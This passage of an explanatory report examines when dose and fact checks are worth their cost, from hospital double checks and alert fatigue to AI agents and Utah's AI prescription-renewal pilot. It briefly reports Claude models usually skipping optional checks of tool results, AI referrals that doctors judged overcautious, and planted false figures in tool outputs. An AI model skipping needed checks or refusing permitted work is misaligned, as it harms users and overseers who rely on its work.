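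| Setting | What the researchers timed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney children's wards | The second nurse's time per dose | 6.4 |
| American children's intensive care | A whole double check, compared with a single check | 9.7 and 1.94 |
| 2026 simulation trial | Extra time per set of medicines | 4.96 (2.10–7.83) |
| Geriatric ward | Estimated saving per dose from single checks | 1.0 |

*Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021) describes a short timing exercise in the American unit. Nurses took between 2 and 32 minutes to find a colleague, 7.5 on average. Meanwhile the patient waited for the dose, and the first nurse's computer stayed locked until the second nurse signed. Recording the check took another 5.25 to 8.5 minutes. The average search and the recording together took longer than the 9.7 minutes the team later reported for a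 whole double check, so the exercise may have included some unusually slow checks.

The team estimated that dropping the mandatory checks saved about five hours of nursing time a day. The later figures give a similar estimate of about four hours, based on about 31 of these doses a day and 7.8 minutes saved on each.

Searching for a second nurse also affects other patients. Westbrook writes that the search often interrupts another clinical task, and that patients can wait longer for pain relief or urgent antibiotics. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses skip these checks. The second nurse may have been preparing another patient's dose, and interrupted nurses make more mistakes. None of the time and money figures includes errors caused by these interruptions.

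A rough calculation shows how the cost of preventing an injury depends on the medicine. Suppose that one dose in five contains an error and that a second nurse raises the detection rate by 11.4 percentage points, as in the 2026 trial. The hospital would catch one extra error for every 44 double checks, which would take 4.7 hours of the second nurse's time and cost about A$260. If 2% of those errors would have injured someone, preventing one injury would cost nearly A$13,000. If 20% would have, it would cost about A$1,300. The real costs are probably higher, since nurses on real wards rarely check independently.

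### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Software alerts take almost no effort to produce, and hospitals produce a great many. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction warnings. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

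Clinicians are often right to override an alert. Pharmaceutical Press cites an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts over ten months were clinically appropriate. But clinicians also override useful alerts. The systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reports that they overrode 82% to 96.8% of dose alerts, depending on the study. Assessors judged 43.9% to 88.8% of those overrides appropriate, so between about a ninth and more than half were not.

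In 2023, the software at one large Alabama hospital produced 101,492 drug allergy alerts, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). Fewer than one alert in ten concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of all cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. The researchers think the hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts.

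Prescribers also overrode 98.5% of the alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Many of those patients may have tolerated the drug before, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But the rate was almost the same for milder reactions, which suggests that severity made little difference to the decision. Doctors there told the researchers informally that they expect false alarms and click any reason to get past them. Masud and colleagues also cite research that links inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug.

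Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the causes of alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians (*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*). For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. Six newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time, so the number of alerts and their repetition seem to matter more than familiarity. These are associations, and busy clinicians with complicated patients may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

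Override rates are an imperfect measure of alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts because there are too many. A high rate can mean that clinicians are worn out or that the alerts are poor. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. No one knows how many irrelevant alerts a prescriber can tolerate, according to *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*. The same paper cites a hospital where tenfold dosing errors with psychiatric drugs fell from 5% to 3% after it introduced dose alerts, so giving up on alerts could mean more dosing errors.

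### A rule for deciding

The costs and benefits fit into one inequality. A check is worth doing when

p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·L

Here p is the chance that the value is wrong, and d is the detection rate, the chance that the check catches a wrong value. H is the harm avoided by catching it. The cost of the check is c, the false alarm rate is f, and L is the loss from withholding or delaying a correct answer. H, c and L have to be in the same unit, such as dollars.

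The left side is the expected benefit, since a check prevents harm only if the value is wrong and the check catches it. The c on the right applies to every check, whether or not the value is wrong. The last term applies only when the check flags a correct value by mistake.

The detection rate, d, must be the rate for the errors that could actually be present. If the feverish child's record gives 26 kg instead of 26 lb, a second drug reference cannot catch the error, so d is zero and the check isn't worth doing for that fault, however serious the overdose. Even a check that detects 80% of errors prevents only 16% if users dismiss four out of five alarms without reading them.

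Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, apply similar reasoning to agents that act on stored information. In their example, an agent can reasonably use a shipping address saved 60 days ago to send printed documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The address is equally likely to be wrong in both cases, and only H differs. They also point out that a check has no value unless its result could change what the agent does next.

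As the possible harm grows, the best choice can move from answering at once to checking, and then to withholding the answer without a check. Suppose that 5% of values are wrong, a check is right 90% of the time, withholding an answer costs 1 unit, and checking costs 0.1. The agent should answer at once if a wrong value would cost less than 5.3 units, and check if it would cost between 5.3 and 152. Above 152, even a value that passed would carry too much risk to justify paying for the check. (The inequality gives the same lower limit if H is the harm minus the 1 unit lost by withholding.)

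Wang and colleagues tested a program based on these ideas in simulated tasks. It spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither let a harmful action through. The program was still very cautious, allowing only 44% of the proposed actions.

A similar comparison applies when choosing between a light check, which uses few resources, and a better one that uses more. In *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, Anand and Singh (2026) show mathematically that the better check is worth the extra resources only if it prevents enough additional harm. They also consider a light check that relies on a tool that sometimes fails. As signs of a fault build up, the agent should switch to an independent check, or stop checking if the independent one uses too many resources. Their model leaves out false alarms, which can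 be the biggest drawback of checking.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an agent gives 10,000 answers, and 100 of them are wrong. If a check catches 80 of the wrong answers and also flags 2% of the 9,900 correct ones, it raises 80 real alarms and 198 false ones, so only 29% of its alarms are real. If the false alarm rate falls to 0.2%, there are about 20 false alarms, and 80% of the alarms are real.

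| Answers that are wrong | False alarm rate | Errors caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8 | 20 | 29% |

These numbers are invented, but for any check, the more accurate the agent, the larger the share of alarms that are false. A check that worked well with an unreliable agent may therefore need a lower false alarm rate after a switch to a more accurate one.

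A check can be worthwhile even if it often raises false alarms. In the first row, if the check itself uses almost no resources, it is worthwhile whenever the harm avoided is more than about 2.5 times the loss from a false alarm. A serious overdose would easily meet that condition. But people may learn to dismiss frequent alarms, as prescribers do, which would lower the detection rate.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) concludes that automated citation checkers can be expensive to deploy even when they cost little to run. It tested 13 tools for spotting invented references in research papers and found false alarm rates from 4.3% to 70.2%. If 2% of references were invented, only about 16% of those flagged by the most precise independent tool would actually be invented. Several small models flagged more than 95% of all references, so someone would have had to check nearly everything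 by hand.

Access to databases made some of the models worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised about 3.4 times as many false alarms with lookups as without, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. A dose checker could make the same mistake with a medicine that is missing from one formulary, so it should report a missing entry as "no answer" rather than as a conflict.

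The best results came from running a rule-based checker first and sending only the uncertain references to a language model. One such pair caught 99% of the invented references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. If 2% of references were invented, about two thirds of its flags would still be false. The researchers developed the rules alongside the test, so these results are probably optimistic.

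### What a check costs an agent

The main drawbacks of an agent's checks are delay, computation, false alarms, and the risk that a user who gets no answer turns to a worse source.

A check usually adds only a short delay. In the citation test, most models took between 1 and 10 seconds per reference, and the slowest typically took 19. A parent asking about a fever can wait that long, though the delays from several checks in a row would add up. Someone dealing with a poisoning should not have to wait for any check.

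Computation is also cheap compared with nursing. Each check by the Sydney nurses cost A$5.90, not counting the cost of any alarms. Suppose an automated check costs one cent and has a false alarm rate of 2%. The false alarms then cost more than the computation if the average loss from each one exceeds 50 cents. A call to a pharmacist or a late dose could easily cause a larger loss than that.

The number of nurses limits how much a hospital can check. When checks are automated and cheap, the limit seems to be false alarms and people's attention instead, though no study has tested this for doses. A developer could run ten checks on every answer, but if each wrongly flagged 2% of correct answers and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would flag about 18% of correct answers.

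The fourth drawback of a check is that a parent who gets no answer may use an old dosing chart, ask a relative or try another chatbot. In the first row of the table, an answer that the check stops has a 29% chance of being wrong. If the parent's next source is wrong more than 29% of the time, withholding the answer makes an error more likely. With the lower false alarm rate, that threshold rises to 80%. Both thresholds assume that every parent turns to the other source and that its errors are as harmful as those in the withheld answers.

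The developer pays for the computation, while the family bears the harm from an error and most of the loss from a false alarm. A developer who considers only its own expenses could easily choose the wrong amount of checking.

One way to keep costs down is to check at the right moment. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a test in which coding agents solved 76.6% of tasks when checks ran only in the closing phase. Those checks covered 4% of steps, and the runs cost 1.29 times as much as runs without checks. When checks ran every fifth step, they covered 21% of steps and the agents solved 75.0% of tasks. The difference is small, but the extra checks clearly didn't help. For doses, the natural moment to check is after the agent has drafted its answer and before the parent sees it.

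Another option is to save expensive checks for doubtful cases. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, show that the best policy has two thresholds. The software accepts an answer if a cheap check scores it above the upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below the lower one, and uses the expensive check in between. In their tests on mathematics and multi-step decisions, this policy was about as reliable as using the expensive check every time. It works only if the cheap check's scores are informative, and a planted false dose that fits every rule could score very well.

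Developers can also separate exact rules from uncertain ones. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a rule-based checker on 9,930 computer commands. The full checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Its two exact tests, for grammar and for whether a program existed, caught half of the errors with no false alarms. A dose checker could likewise reject a missing unit or a failed calculation outright, and flag an unusual dose for further checking.

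### Which facts deserve the strictest check

A stricter check usually catches more errors and raises more false alarms. Althoubi's figures can illustrate when that trade is worthwhile, although they come from commands and not doses. Suppose that 1% of answers are wrong. Moving from the exact rules to the full checker catches another 45.8% of the errors but flags 10% of the correct answers. Leaving aside computation, the change pays when

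0.01 × 0.458 × H > 0.99 × 0.10 × L

or when H is more than about 22 times L. The strict check would therefore suit an insulin dose much better than a question about whether to take a vitamin with food.

H depends on both the drug and what happens after the error. *Costs and Cost-Effectiveness of User-Testing of Health Professionals' Guidelines*, which models errors with injected medicines in British hospitals, uses separate probabilities for a second nurse catching an error and for an uncaught error doing no harm. At home there is usually no second nurse, so the same wrong dose does more harm on average there than on a ward.

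Four features of a fact push it towards the strictest check:

- **High-alert medicines.** H is higher by definition, and ISMP already reserves double checks for some of these medicines.
- **Children.** Doses often depend on weight, which adds a measurement, a unit and a calculation that can go wrong, so p is higher. H is higher too, because children have less physical reserve and can seldom spot a mistake themselves.
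- **A narrow margin between an effective dose and a harmful one.** A small error can then do harm, so the permitted range has to be tight. A tight range will flag more correct doses, and the greater harm avoided is what justifies those false alarms.
- **Acts that cannot be undone.** Nobody can take back an injection, whereas an agent that has withheld a correct answer can give it a minute later. That makes H large compared with L.

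A child's paracetamol dose has at least two of these features, since it depends on weight and can't be taken back once swallowed. The antidote, acetylcysteine, prevents liver damage if doctors give it early, but someone has to notice the error first. It is therefore worth asking about the child's weight and the bottle, even though most parents' answers will confirm what the agent already has, whereas a pharmacy's opening hours are not worth looking up twice.

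Developers should probably decide in advance which facts need strict checks instead of leaving the choice to the agent. Wang and colleagues treat a model's stated confidence as only one clue to whether a value is wrong, because models tend to be overconfident. The Claude models that could choose whether to check a tool's result usually skipped the check. With a fixed list, software can detect that a question concerns a child or insulin without having to determine whether the answer is wrong.

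The list also has to determine how firmly the software intervenes. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* recommends mandatory alerts for drugs a patient must not take, warnings for wrong doses or frequencies, and reminders for low-risk problems. In the hospital it studied, warnings stopped only 54.2% of the prescriptions they flagged. That may be acceptable for a slightly high dose of a safe drug, but a tenfold overdose for a child should trigger a mandatory alert, since mandatory alerts stopped nearly all the prescriptions they flagged.

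Such a list tends to grow. Westbrook notes that many hospitals have added medicines to their mandatory double checks even as barcode scanning and electronic records took over some of the work. An agent's developer would also be tempted to add a check after each reported error, and would have less reason to hold back because another automated check needs no extra staff. Before adding one, the developer could measure how many correct answers it would block and how many errors it would catch that the existing checks miss.

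## What should the agent tell the user, and when should a person take over?

An agent should tell the user the dose, the facts the dose depends on, and anything nobody has checked. When an important fact is missing or disputed, a person should take over. Even a correct answer can lead to a mistake, because people often misread good advice or measure the right dose wrongly. Human review has limits too. AI software has processed prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026. Doctors there agreed with most of its recommendations, but they judged them on the information the software had gathered.

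### What a checked answer should contain

The parent of the feverish child needs the dose in millilitres and milligrams, the time between doses and the daily maximum. The answer should also list the child's weight and age and the strength of the bottle, and say where each came from, because the parent may be the only person who can spot an error in them. It should name the reference and give its date.

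A bare label such as "verified" would mislead users. In fault A, where the record gives a weight of 26 lb as 26 kg, software could correctly report that the arithmetic and the drug reference agree, yet the dose would still be more than double the correct one. The agent should therefore tell the user what the check compared and what it left out.

Suppose an American parent has confirmed the weight and read out the bottle's label. If the checks agree, the answer might be:

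> The dose is 5 mL (160 mg) of acetaminophen, measured with an oral syringe. Doses should be at least four hours apart, with no more than four in 24 hours. This is for a two-year-old who weighs 26 lb (11.8 kg) and a bottle marked 160 mg per 5 mL. You gave me the weight and the concentration. The dose comes from the MedlinePlus table for children (page dated …) and matches the Children's Tylenol label, and the weight fits your child's age. Nobody has checked whether your child has liver disease or has already had acetaminophen today, including in a cold medicine. If either is true, you should ask a pharmacist or doctor before giving this dose.

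If the record and the parent disagree about the weight, it might be:

> Please don't give a dose yet. The health record lists your child's weight as 26 kg, but you said 26 lb, which is 11.8 kg. The record's figure would more than double the dose. Weigh your child if you can, and read me the strength on the bottle. A pharmacist can also work out the dose with you. If your child has already had too much, call Poison Control now at 1-800-222-1222, even if they seem well. If they are having a seizure, are struggling to breathe or won't wake up, call 911.

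The second answer starts with the instruction in case the parent reads no further. It leaves out both possible volumes because a hurried reader could pick the wrong one. Agents often notice a conflict without mentioning it, so ordinary software should insert the warning whenever a check finds a conflict.

### What people do with a correct answer

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home. The models behind the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full descriptions directly. Participants using the chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the group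 without them.

Users often left out important details and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. These omissions are one more reason for an agent to ask about the weight and the bottle, since a parent may not know they matter. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

Measuring the dose is another source of error. In *Liquid Medication Errors and Dosing Tools* (Yin et al., 2016), 2,110 parents each measured nine doses of liquid medicine. Of these parents, 84.4% were off by more than 20% at least once, and 21.0% measured more than twice the right amount at least once. These shares would be lower for a single dose. The odds of an error were 4.6 times as high with a cup as with an oral syringe, which is why the first model answer mentions a syringe.

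Confident wording can also discourage people from checking. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a simulated AI search tool. When the tool's answers began by expressing doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

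*Automation bias*, a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, found that wrong advice from decision software raised clinicians' risk of making a wrong decision by 26%, compared with having no software. A parent has less knowledge than a clinician for spotting a wrong answer, so the effect could be larger at home.

### What developers tell their models about tools and doubt

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not commands. It also tells the model to trust each channel according to how secure it is, and to express no more or less confidence than it has. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, gave instructions in tool outputs no authority. It advised models to mention uncertainty when doing so would or should change what the user does.

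The rule about instructions protects against hidden commands in web pages. It does little against false numbers, because a planted figure such as 25 mg/kg contains no command to refuse. The guidance on trust and uncertainty is more relevant, but it only helps with errors the model notices.

OpenAI's test for mentioning uncertainty works well for doses. A parent who learns that nobody has confirmed the bottle's strength can read the label. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes gives them nothing to do, and they will probably learn to skip it.

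### When to pass the question to a person

Who should take over depends on what is in doubt and how urgent it is. The table is a sketch for the paracetamol example, not a clinical protocol.

| Situation | Who should take over |
|---|---|
| The weight, the bottle's strength or the effect of another medicine is unclear | A pharmacist |
| The child is under three months old, has liver disease or is getting worse | A doctor |
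| The child may have had too much, or swallowed the wrong product | A poison centre, at once, even without symptoms |
| The child is having a seizure, is struggling to breathe or won't wake up | Emergency services |

The agent should pass on the inputs, where each came from and any conflicts between them, but withhold the dose it calculated until the pharmacist or doctor has worked one out. A pharmacist who has already seen "390 mg" would check the dose with that figure already in mind. The pharmacist or doctor also needs access to something the agent lacked, such as the child, a set of scales or the family doctor's notes.

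Withholding a correct answer can do more harm than giving a slightly wrong one. Someone who is having a severe allergic reaction and holding a prescribed adrenaline injector needs to use it immediately and call an ambulance. The injector holds a fixed dose, so pausing to confirm the person's weight would delay treatment without changing the dose. In an emergency, an agent should give the emergency number and the accepted first steps before it runs any checks. The number should come from a short list that people maintain for each country, because a web search can return another country's poison line.

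In less urgent cases, the agent can withhold the disputed part and answer the rest. For example, while the parent looks for the scales, the agent can still explain which symptoms need a doctor.

### How the Utah pilot divides the work

Utah has tried a formal version of this hand-over. The state waived some of its licensing rules so that Doctronic, an AI health company, could renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft. The software may renew 192 medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug.

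A patient first proves their identity and photographs the bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If the database lists a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a clinician takes over. This design is sound because the software doesn't choose between the two doses. But a label and a pharmacy record usually come from the same prescription, so they will match even if the original doctor prescribed the wrong dose.

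The software then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It must pass complex cases and conflicting information to a doctor. Patients can request a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it back.

Under the agreement, doctors check each of the software's renewal decisions for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

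Medical Economics (2026) and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* give a different figure for the initial review, 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement sorts its medicines into nine groups, so if those are the classes, doctors would check 2,250 renewals in advance. The state can amend the plan in writing, which might explain the difference. For the second stage, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample, but the agreement requires a review of every case.

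The count matters because small samples can easily miss rare errors. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous. The chance that 250 reviewed renewals include no dangerous one is

0.999²⁵⁰ = 0.78

After 1,250 reviews the chance is still 29%. The second stage also protects patients less than the first, because the doctor may not find a mistake until after the patient has taken the medicine.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure but sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce does set one for a similar pilot by another company, Legion, whose software must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Legion's software must also hand over to a person at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy.

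### What the first nine months showed

Results for the first five months, published in May, were mostly favourable. Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that in the other 9% the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

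The 97% figure is generous because a recommendation counts as wrong only if both doctors object. If two doctors each independently spotted 70% of unsafe renewals, they would both object to only 49% of them. For safety, one well-founded objection should be enough to stop a renewal.

The software sent the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overcautious. That is about 9% of all cases, which seems a tolerable rate of false alarms in an early trial. The state took a similar view in its data sheet, reported by TechTarget, calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome". Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would also let more unsafe renewals through unless the software became better at distinguishing them from safe ones.

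Later figures were less favorable. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the public radio station KUER published data on October 22 that Doctronic had reported to the state. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, about a quarter. The earlier figure of 72% probably left out many requests that never reached a decision, such as those for medicines not on the list.

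Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with the AI. If they reviewed every renewal the AI completed, that is at least 2.2% of them. These 13 may not have harmed anyone, and a doctor reviewing them in advance could have stopped them. But at that rate, the software does not seem to have been ready to work without that review.

Doctronic reports no adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reported no serious incidents in an undated update about three months into the pilot, and rated the disagreements between doctors and the software as minor-to-moderate risks at most. As in hospitals, a count of reported incidents will miss harm that nobody connects with the medicine. The update also said that an outside security test had found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but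 that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

### Rules and missing data

The most important objection is that the software may lack the data it needs to escalate a case. In *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (JAMA Internal Medicine, August 2026), Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues pointed out that public documents don't show that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes their conclusion: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

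A patient may be taking metformin, a diabetes drug on Doctronic's list, without knowing that their kidneys have weakened since the last prescription. They truthfully report feeling well, and the bottle matches the pharmacy record, so nothing triggers a rule that refers patients with poor kidney function to a doctor. A reviewing doctor who sees only the same file may approve the renewal too, because the blood test that would change the decision is in another clinic's records.

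In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had acknowledged in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a full health record could reveal new diagnoses, abnormal blood tests or a recent decision to stop a drug, none of which reliably appears in pharmacy data. It also accepted that this information matters most in long-term treatment, which the pilot covers.

The office still decided against requiring the records. It argued that many ordinary renewals rely on little information and that Utah pharmacists are already allowed to give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude people who most need the service. The memorandum also cites an estimate that links missed medicines to about 125,000 American deaths a year, but that number covers every reason for missing them, and an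 easier renewal won't help someone who can't afford the drug or chooses not to take it.

The office also argued that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list itself seems to contradict this. Nonalgorithmic gives levothyroxine (a thyroid hormone) and a heart-failure drug as examples of drugs that need blood tests to be used safely, and the memorandum names metformin among the drugs for which kidney tests are relevant.

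The office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and record why any decline. It also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, would come off the list. Patients on certain drugs that prevent blood clots would answer questions about bleeding, recent procedures and other medicines, and any "yes" would send the request to a doctor. Later renewals of those drugs would need current lab results on file.

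That last proposal partly answers the objection in JAMA Internal Medicine. A rule can be triggered by a missing blood test, even though it can't evaluate a result it has never received. The dose check for the feverish child does this when it returns "no answer" because nobody has read the bottle. Such a rule only works if someone has foreseen which information is essential, and it will send more people to a doctor.

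### Critics and defenders

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after the launch. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The American College of Physicians adds that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient's condition is getting worse.

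The state refused, and in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the pilot and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. This reply addresses concerns about the first stage better than concerns about later stages. In July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

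Critics also doubt that the pilot will produce good evidence. Daniel Aaron, a law professor and physician at the University of Utah, sees flaws in how Doctronic collects its data and wants the state to suspend and redesign the programme, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted that there were no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings. The state has since published some results and begun its own review. Nonalgorithmic reports that the review uses ten volunteer clinicians.

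It is also unclear who is responsible for a mistake. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's memorandum proposed that the company delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals under the pilot. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and the company has malpractice insurance, but a patient may still struggle to establish whether the fault lay with the software, a reviewing doctor or the pharmacy. Doctronic could make that easier by giving each patient a record of the information the software used and the name of any doctor who approved the renewal.
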